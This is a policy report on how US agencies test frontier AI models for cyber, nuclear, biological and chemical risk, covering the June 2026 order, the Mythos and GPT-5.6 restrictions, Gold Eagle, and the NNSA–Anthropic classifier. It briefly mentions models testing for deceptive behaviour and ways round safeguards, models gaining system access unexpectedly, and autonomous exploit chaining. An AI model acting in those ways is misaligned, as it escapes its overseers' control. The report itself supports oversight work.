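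A participating developer would first ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it early to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public might not get the model until well after that period ends, though many summaries describe it as a review before public release.

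CAISI had already been testing unreleased models by agreement with their developers before the order, although Ropes & Gray, a law firm, called the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation of frontier AI capabilities" (Ropes & Gray (2026)). The order added the secret threshold, the NSA director's authority over it and the government's part in choosing early users. It does not settle how CAISI's existing tests relate to the new process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order did not make clear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

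Trump also ordered CISA to issue binding directives within 30 days to speed up the protection of civilian government networks. It was to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Under NSM-25, CISA had mainly passed on another agency's guidance. It now helps design the scheme for controlling early access to powerful models.

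### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

The administration restricted models from both companies before the framework was ready. It did not follow the order's division of duties in either case.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the directive, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for general use, while Anthropic had lifted some safeguards in Mythos. According to *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, the government told Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company disabled both versions for everyone. Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations and were moving towards allowing Fable's return.

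The National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy next asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, citing Axios. Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and sought to ensure that the relevant agencies had tested and approved it before a wider launch. OpenAI announced the limited preview on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad release by 8 July, about twelve days later.

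Commerce and the two White House offices formally advise the agencies that run the scheme, but in June they were the ones that intervened. Commerce could also restrict a model under export-control law without relying on the June order, a power the NSA lacked.

Trump's ban on licensing only prevents officials from using the order's section on frontier models as the legal basis for a licensing system. It doesn't take away their powers under other laws, and the action against Anthropic shows how far one of those powers extends.

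OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". In its announcement, the company presented the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Fortune (2026) reports that it also opposed making this kind of access the "long-term default".

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

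The clearinghouse was one of the order's first publicly visible results. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the order called for the Treasury to form it by 2 July, and that the White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, so the Treasury may well have formed it on time.

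The Gold Eagle clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software flaws, checks reported flaws, ranks them by urgency and helps distribute patches. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone confirms that it is real, tells the maintainer and gets a patch to the people running the software. More capable models make this harder because AI tools can produce reports faster than maintainers can work through them, and several teams may waste time scanning the same program.

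Outside parties report AI-discovered flaws through a platform that officials developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The clearinghouse also searches for flaws using closed commercial models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The administration was therefore planning to use Mythos to protect American software about a month after restricting foreign nationals' access to a version of the model.

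The Treasury isn't an obvious choice, because CISA already works with critical infrastructure and helped lead the 2021 response to a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement at the launch stressed protecting banks, which may partly explain the choice. CISA still seems to do much of the work, since GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* credits it with releasing the system in collaboration with the Treasury.

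The clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust the government enough to report what they find, according to GovCIO. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details of models and vulnerabilities in federal systems gives hackers an attractive target. It also notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The White House says Gold Eagle uses existing authorities and resources, so the work does not have to wait for Congress, but it competes with other tasks for staff and money.

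### A finished but unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to develop the classified tests and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, which companies had seen it or when it would take effect.

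The next day, White House staff briefed selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that the administration did not plan to publish the document. It was unclear which trusted partners would get early access or whether any foreign government could be among them. That matters to the Five Eyes governments, which OpenAI had been approaching directly in April.

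The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House official still defended withholding the framework, telling Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. The official asserted the administration's discretion without giving a reason for using it. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train or configure a model to score just below it. It is harder to see how hiding the confidentiality terms or the method for choosing partners, for example, improves security.

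Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the August deadline may have changed the formal arrangements more than the testing. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unresolved issues which models it would cover and how it would treat foreign governments.

The order also appears to have contributed to CAISI's silence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies carried out the order. If the report is right, CAISI stopped publishing on officials' instructions and not simply because staff left, and the public lost an existing source of test results while the new one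 remained secret.

### GPT-6 Astra and the voluntary review

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, came up for review after the agencies had completed the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber in the company's own risk classification. By this OpenAI meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

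Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra found two zero-day vulnerabilities during testing and combined them in a single attack. OpenAI was disclosing both flaws to the software's maintainers. It had also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop suspected unauthorised activity.

The first question under the June order is whether Astra is a covered frontier model. A model with these abilities would probably meet a threshold that Trump ordered in response to Mythos. But OpenAI's Critical label doesn't bind the NSA, whose threshold is secret. The order doesn't require the NSA director to announce a designation, and there is no public sign of one for Astra.

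The government did review Astra. On 2 September Lutnick interviewed Altman at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, and Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Altman called the voluntary review a "productive process". His comment confirms that OpenAI cooperated, but it doesn't show which agencies tested the model, how long they had it or whether they asked for changes. The praise is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI was close to releasing Astra and had good reason to be polite about its reviewers.

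OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Trump wanted the framework to encourage this kind of staged access, but OpenAI might have done the same without it, as Anthropic had with Mythos in April. Public sources don't establish whether officials helped choose the partners. More is known about GPT-5.6, which the government reviewed before the framework existed, because OpenAI publicly objected to the restrictions.

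### Objections to the scheme

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized the secrecy, complaining that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller laboratories also have a commercial worry, and Nolan (2026) describes critics' fear that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A company that the White House did not brief has to consider joining a scheme without having read the terms, which its largest competitors have helped to revise.

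The White House replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. Nvidia, which supports open-source AI, sent staff to the August briefing, where participants discussed open-source models. Even so, Stan reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework also fits their products badly, because a company can restrict an online service to trusted partners for a few weeks but can't recall a model's published weights once people have downloaded them.

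Others fear that officials will use their role in the process to punish opponents and reward friends. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument in the most detail. It argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 just after seeing the government force Anthropic's models offline. Conner also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other.

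The election example is hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His argument about pressure is stronger, because the order gives officials no power to delay GPT-5.6, yet OpenAI changed its launch after a White House request and waited for approval before going further. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and it may have shared some of the government's concerns, but Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and made clear that OpenAI had planned an open launch. According to Business Standard, the administration did not regard its approach as heavy-handed and wanted to ensure that companies had adequate safeguards.

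The order also sets no standard of evidence for the NSA to meet before it treats a model as covered, and it provides no appeal. Test results go to developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The reported reason for holding back GPT-5.6 was its "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with another company's product that gives developers nothing precise to test against. Mondaq points out that the order has no criteria for selecting trusted partners either.

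This objection would matter less if the scheme were purely advisory, because officials who can only make suggestions don't need to prove their case, and a company that finds the evidence weak can release its model anyway. It becomes much more serious if companies treat the suggestions as instructions. As a remedy, Conner proposes that Congress give the president an explicit but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and a way for Congress to overrule him. This would give the government more formal power than the June order does, but also give companies a clear decision to challenge.

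The Business Software Alliance, whose members include large software companies, views the order more favourably. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* and said it would prioritise critical infrastructure and the early repair of vulnerabilities. The best argument for the order is that even an imperfect head start could help hospitals and banks fix their systems before attackers have a comparable model. However, any developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the criteria could be too narrow or the review too short to find some risks.

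The scheme is narrow by design, with a threshold that measures only cyber capability. It would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking, so officials would have to learn about such a model through CAISI's separate agreements or from the developer. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continued shift from AI safety under Biden, meaning concern with how models themselves behave, to AI security.

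The administration has addressed some of the wider concerns through a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December 2026 to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also agreed to announce controls on whether models gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". These commitments go beyond the cyber threshold, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

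## Nuclear and radiological risk: the Energy Department

A company can't test its model's advice on building a nuclear weapon by following it, the way it can run attack code to see whether it works. Most of the people who could judge the advice work for governments that forbid them to discuss it. In NSM-25, Biden kept nuclear and radiological risk out of AISI's tests and gave the lead to the Energy Department (DOE), acting mainly through the NNSA. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) This duty no longer appears in the public documents, but the NNSA had begun the work before Biden assigned it.

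### Restricted data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and the production of the material that fuels them, in a separate category of secrets called "restricted data", unless the government has declassified it. People need a clearance and an official reason to see this information, and many of those who have both work for DOE or its laboratories.

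This affects testing in two ways. Testers may need restricted data to tell whether a model's answer is correct, since a confident answer with a fatal mistake is much less dangerous than a correct one. The answer may also contain restricted data, if the model has worked out something the government still keeps secret, and then the test records need protection too. In the 2024 White House memorandum, Biden told DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider a related problem when they revised their declassification policies: AI systems had already extracted information that earlier readers couldn't get from redacted documents.

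Secrecy may also have discouraged outside research. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, notes that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. It suggests that developers see little chance of progress without nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

The danger may be smaller than in biology or cyber. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, argues in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and mature security systems already do much to protect nuclear materials and facilities. Someone with a perfect weapon design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and closely guarded. The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, whose ingredients are easier to find, and for a government that already has the material and lacks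 only the design. The forum still considers it essential to assess the risk.

### What Biden asked DOE to build

Section 3.3(f)(iii) of NSM-25 gave DOE until 21 February 2025 to "seek to develop" a capability for rapid, systematic testing. DOE needed facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used restricted data and secret information about threats. The tests were to consist of automated evaluations, which DOE had to update regularly, and human red-teaming. Automated evaluations let testers put the same questions to many models quickly. In red-teaming, experts try to draw dangerous output from a model and can follow up on partial answers, which a fixed set of questions doesn't allow.

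DOE also had to set up the technical and legal means of moving models into these facilities. This was a large part of the job because a developer's model is among its most valuable secrets, and the government's computers also hold secrets. Biden wanted the facilities to accept government models, companies' proprietary models and open-weight models.

By 22 April 2025, DOE was to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities. It had 30 days after the model became available to the NNSA at a suitable classification level. The 30-day period therefore began only when a company delivered its model, and a company that didn't want the test could decline to deliver it.

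The evaluations had to cover models without significant changes and, where appropriate, models that testers had altered to improve their performance. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, can add specialist knowledge or stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Biden did not explicitly ask AISI to test altered models.

DOE's first yearly assessment for the president was due on 21 July 2025 and had to summarise each evaluation and judge the methods. Unlike AISI, which only had to report on past fixes, DOE also had to recommend whether anyone needed to take corrective action, including to keep restricted data from leaking.

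### The Action Plan, NSPM-11 and the Genesis Mission

The 2025 Action Plan made nuclear risk part of the CBRNE evaluations that CAISI leads. In the text held by AGORA, CAISI's partners in this work are "other agencies with relevant expertise". DOE is the obvious candidate for the nuclear part, but the entry doesn't name it. Other entries do, including one on recruiting AI researchers for government evaluations. The plan therefore overlapped with NSM-25, which still gave DOE the lead. The two may not have conflicted much in practice, since Lutnick had not mentioned nuclear weapons among CAISI's priorities.

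Trump ended the overlap on 5 June 2026 by rescinding NSM-25. NSPM-11 gives DOE several duties, but the public text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. DOE helps plan secure computing facilities, works with willing companies to protect their technology, and sets up exchanges of data and models with the military and intelligence agencies. The White House gave responsibility for standard testing methods for national security AI to ODNI and to the Defense Department, acting through the NSA. The instruction to test models for nuclear risk may have moved to the classified annex.

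DOE's most distinctive task in NSPM-11 is to develop ways to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the order requires the Energy Secretary to set up an "American Science and Security Platform" as the programme's infrastructure. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes the programme's aim as connecting supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

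The NNSA responded by asking companies and universities for ideas on classified AI development, training data and partnerships, with replies due by 23 January 2026. It said it wanted to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". Computers that can run such models securely could also be used to test commercial ones, so the Genesis Mission may indirectly help with the earlier duty to do that testing. But its purpose is to make AI more useful to nuclear scientists, and it could succeed without anyone checking what information about weapons public chatbots give their users.

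### The NNSA and Anthropic

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, six months before Biden signed NSM-25. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later received Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pilot programme was to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

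DOE and Commerce had agreed on most of the division of work, including DOE's lead role, before the president ordered it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce, which took effect in August, gave DOE the lead on classified and unclassified nuclear evaluations. Commerce was to negotiate access with the companies for both departments. The agreement isn't legally binding and provides no money.

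After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started to build a safeguard. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, in a form it could share with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to make a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. It should flag a request for help with a bomb but not a student's question about reactors or a patient's question about nuclear medicine.

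Anthropic and the NNSA couldn't test the classifier on real conversations because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Instead, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

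Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) drew attention to the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier passed as benign.

The published figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the harmful share is the overall error rate (3.8%) divided by the share of harmful prompts missed (5.2%). Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use, so the 96.2% figure is weak evidence of accuracy on real traffic.

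The absence of false alarms also does not show that the classifier would raise few of them in use. A set of 300 prompts with this mix would include about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of such prompts would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. Most real conversations have nothing to do with nuclear matters and should be easier to sort. But if one conversation in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attempt.

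The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's traffic. People were asking about nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic identified these as harmless using a second tool that summarises flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but people paid to write alarming prompts may be easier to catch than someone posing as a student.

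Anthropic did not disclose how much dangerous information the NNSA's experts had obtained from Claude, and secrecy may prevent it from doing so. It planned to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar ones with the NNSA.

### Testing in 2026

DOE also takes part in testing through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. When AISI set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members included DOE and ten of the national laboratories, and it covered nuclear and radiological security, among other subjects. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

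In March 2026, DOE still claimed on its *AI* page to lead the government's nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models. This is weak evidence that it still had that role, because the claim closely follows a sentence in DOE's 2024 press release about NSM-25, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, and the page may have been out of date.

The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million investment in the NNSA that began in December 2025. One reason it gives is that the agency's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had wanted rapid testing by February 2025. The NNSA could evidently test models, since it had spent a year testing Claude, but ten months after the deadline it apparently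 couldn't do so quickly. The investment also pays for wildfire monitoring and a tool for radiological emergencies, and the fund doesn't show how much goes to AI.

In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, Fortune (2026) reports. Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology.

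It is unclear whether that review interrupted the nuclear tests. Other agencies seem to have distinguished between checking a model for dangers and relying on it for work. The NSA was testing Mythos in April, and CAISI kept its agreement with Anthropic. The NNSA could have continued testing through CAISI even if its own arrangement had ended.

The laboratories also work with OpenAI, but mostly as customers. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* describes a January 2025 agreement to run an OpenAI reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. OpenAI also promised that researchers with security clearances would review how the scientists used its models. Installing a proprietary model inside a weapons laboratory solves some of the transfer problems that Biden wanted DOE to address,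 but the agreement wasn't about testing what the public could learn from the model.

Open-weight models are a larger gap. According to *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, administration officials told developers in August 2026 that the new voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. Those tests concern hacking ability, not nuclear risk. The NNSA can download an open-weight model and test it for nuclear risk without permission, but since June no public directive has required it to.

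### Text or expertise

Which agency tests AI models for nuclear risk has depended more on expertise than on presidential directives. The NNSA was already testing Claude, and had agreed with Commerce to lead, before NSM-25 was issued. It announced the classifier with Anthropic a month after the Action Plan put CAISI in charge of CBRNE evaluations. CAISI had no staff or facilities that could easily replace the weapons laboratories. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Biden's Executive Order 14110 already encouraged cooperation between DOE and Commerce in 2024, and NSM-25 was still in force when the classifier was announced.

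The agreement between DOE and Commerce may now be the main public document that gives DOE the lead. It rests on the departments' own legal powers and runs until August 2029, although either department can leave with 30 days' notice. It lacks NSM-25's main additions, which were a schedule for evaluating new models and a required report to the president. The NNSA may know better than anyone how to test a model, but it still needs a reason to test each new model and a developer willing to provide it.

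Some members of Congress want to supply both by law. On 27 July 2026 Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which would direct the NNSA to set up a nuclear evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), published by Jacobs' office, the bill would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to give DOE secure access to their systems and the technical information needed for a meaningful test. The national laboratories would look for sensitive nuclear information, ways round safeguards, and deceptive or unpredictable behaviour.

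The bill would restore the yearly report but send it to Congress. The first report would be due within a year, and the programme would last seven years. The bill would also make access compulsory, whereas under NSM-25 the NNSA depended on companies' cooperation. Because of the spending threshold, however, a smaller developer could release a capable model without being covered by the law.

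## Biological and chemical risk: who tests the models

In NSM-25, Biden divided the testing of models for biological and chemical risk among AISI, the Energy Department (DOE) and DHS. For nuclear risk, he could choose a department that already had the secrets, the laboratories and the weapons. No department has all the expertise in biology or chemistry, because universities, drug companies and several public agencies share the knowledge, most of which is unclassified. Of the three testers, only AISI's successor kept a named task in the Action Plan, and neither of Trump's June 2026 directives publicly assigns the testing to anyone.

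### The split in NSM-25

AISI was responsible for unclassified testing, and both its tests and its guidance for developers were to cover biological and chemical weapons. The guidance was advisory for companies, but the White House memorandum required federal agencies to follow it, where feasible, if they built and released models trained largely on biological or chemical data.

Biden put no single agency in charge of classified testing for biological and chemical risk. For cyber and nuclear risk, he told one agency each to build a testing capability by February 2025. For biological and chemical risk, he wrote that "the United States Government" shall advance classified evaluations, starting with a roadmap that DOE, DHS and AISI had to draw up by 22 May 2025 in consultation with the Defense Department. They had to consider which evaluations to run, on what scale and in what order, how to protect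 sensitive information, and how to maintain the methods over time.

DOE also had to set up a pilot project by 21 July 2025, with staff and facilities "capable of conducting classified tests". This duty was weaker than its nuclear one because DOE did not have to test any particular model within 30 days of receiving it or give the president a yearly assessment of biological and chemical results.

DHS was to advise on whether proposed classified tests were feasible, help interpret the results and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Testers need this help because a score means little on its own. If a model correctly answers most questions about making a nerve agent, the danger depends on who might ask and at which step such people usually fail. Several specialists quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) fear that AI could make chemical attacks easier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo,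 the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. An agency that tracks such groups can tell testers which kinds of help from a model would be most useful to an attacker.

The U.S. Department of Energy described its role more broadly than the memorandum did. In a press release the next day, it said it was responsible for coordinating assessments of "chemical, biological, and other threats" across the government, although Biden had assigned the roadmap to three agencies jointly. Health and Human Services, which has much of the government's expertise on disease, had no named role in the roadmap.

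### Tests that resemble weapons research

The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that the tests were "not misconstrued as offensive capability development". Biden set no such condition on tests for nuclear risk. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, but has joined treaties that forbid developing biological or chemical ones. Those treaties allow protective research, so a project's legality can depend on its purpose, which outsiders can't easily see.

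A foreign government that learned of a thorough test might mistake it for a weapons programme. The testers would try to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, keep the best answers and ask specialists whether the methods would work. They would do this in a secret facility belonging to the department that builds America's nuclear warheads, and classification would make it hard for American officials to prove that the work was only a test.

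A rival that believed such a programme existed might start its own. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, raised a related concern before the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Its *Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that perception rather than capability may drive the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons.

Biden let the agencies choose the safeguards. They could, for example, have barred testers from making anything a model suggested, or required lawyers to approve each test as compliant with the treaties. The Action Plan and the public text of NSPM-11 contain no similar condition for biological or chemical tests. Tests by a civilian standards agency look less like weapons work, but CAISI's agreements with developers also allow classified testing, so the problem remains.

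### The Action Plan and the end of NSM-25

The table follows each task through the public documents.

| Task | NSM-25 | Action Plan | June 2026 order and NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests | AISI | CAISI, as part of its CBRNE evaluations | No assignment |
| Guidance on measuring biological and chemical capabilities | AISI | CAISI and partners to build and update evaluations | No assignment |
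| Roadmap for classified tests | DOE, DHS and AISI | No mention | No mention |
| Threat information and help with results | DHS | Unnamed agencies with relevant expertise | No assignment |
| Pilot with secure facilities | DOE | No mention | No mention |

In AGORA's text, the plan recommends twice, in the section on frontier models and under "Invest in Biosecurity", that CAISI, "national security agencies" and research institutions build evaluations and keep them up to date. The repetition suggests that the White House regarded biology as an important part of CAISI's work. But the recommendation doesn't name the security agencies, so any of them could reasonably think it meant another one, whereas NSM-25 gave DHS and DOE each a task that they could be asked about.

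Leaving the partners unnamed lets CAISI bring in whichever specialists a test requires. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on national security evaluations but expected the plan's value to depend on how the agencies carried it out. He thought the government needed the staff, expertise and legal powers to guard against these risks.

The plan is also narrower than the classified work in NSM-25. It covers "frontier AI systems", while Biden's roadmap and pilot were for "advanced AI models", a phrase that could include specialised biological tools, which need not be large. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in August 2026 that models trained on genomes had designed complete viruses, 16 of which infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses do not infect people.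 Still, tests of general-purpose chatbots would not show what such a model can do.

DOE and DHS formally kept their duties until Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. The roadmap was due twelve days before Lutnick renamed AISI, and the pilot was due two days before the Action Plan came out. Neither appears in later public documents, so Trump did not publicly renew either task. The agencies may still have met their deadlines, because the three agencies had to share the roadmap only with the national security adviser, and DOE did not have to announce its pilot.

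NSPM-11 leaves two places where testing models for biological and chemical risk could continue: the classified annex and an "AI test range for national security use cases", which the White House wants included in a plan for secure computing facilities. The memorandum does not link the range to biology or chemistry. It is addressed to the secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security, among others, but not to the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

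### The DHS office for weapons of mass destruction

DHS also lost the office best suited to the advisory role. A December 2018 law established the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office and, according to the text on GovInfo, gave it the staff and functions of two older offices, one for nuclear detection and one for health. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reports that the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The office's legal authorisation was due for renewal in 2023, but the Senate stalled on it, which left the office vulnerable to Trump's cost-cutters.

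The office mostly did practical work with local authorities. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* reports 1,020 operations, exercises and similar activities that year, along with air monitoring for biological agents in 32 metropolitan areas. It does not mention evaluating AI models, but this is only weak evidence that the office did none, because a public list of achievements might leave out classified advice to another agency.

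The office had closed by May 2026, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a chemical security blog. Coyle attributes the closure to Congress's fiscal year 2026 spending bill for DHS. The department divided the office's staff, money and functions among its other parts, and a civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had run it. Coyle thought some of the moves made sense, such as giving radiation scanners to the border agency that uses them, but he expected the work to lose much of its influence within the department.

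The closure was not complete on paper, because on 14 July OMB (2026) approved a budget schedule for a research account that still carried the office's name. The specialists may still be at DHS, and the department could ask them to advise CAISI, but they no longer have a senior official whose main job is to make sure that this happens.

Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, blames the administration for a wider decline. In his July 2026 report, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*, he counts more than 1,300 staff removed from the parts of DHS that deal with terrorism. The report is partisan, and according to Coyle, Congress itself ordered the closure of the weapons office. The administration may since have changed direction. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump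 administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes it as reviving biosecurity work that it had earlier cut, because of growing fears about AI.

### The trial with novices

The agencies were preparing to test for a danger that is hard to measure, because a model may know a great deal of biology without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI models. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, against 6.6% of those without.

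The trial gives no sign that the models of 2025 turned beginners into competent virologists. It is much less informative about smaller effects, because only four of 77 people in one group and five of 76 in the other succeeded. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate by four-fifths or almost tripled it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

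SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research organisation, studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports their conclusion that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and rarely write down, was not the only barrier for the novices who failed. If this common explanation were the whole one, better chatbots might not help much.

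That finding makes the trial less reassuring about later models, which may make fewer mistakes. Automation could weaken the other barrier too. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended investing in automated chemistry and biology laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, and users of these laboratories would need less hands-on skill.

Trained scientists might also misuse a model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A trained biologist already has many of the skills that the novices lacked and may need help with only one difficult step. A trial of novices can't show how useful a model is to such a biologist. Anthropic's report shows that the company found the use worrying, but not that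 anyone was close to making a weapon.

Fully autonomous misuse is a more remote risk on present evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative, bought materials for one or released a pathogen.

### Thresholds in the hands of developers

None of the presidential documents sets a level of biological or chemical capability at which the government treats a model as dangerous. The June 2026 order does have a cyber threshold, which is secret, and an official is responsible for it. In biology, each developer decides when a model needs stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards are good enough.

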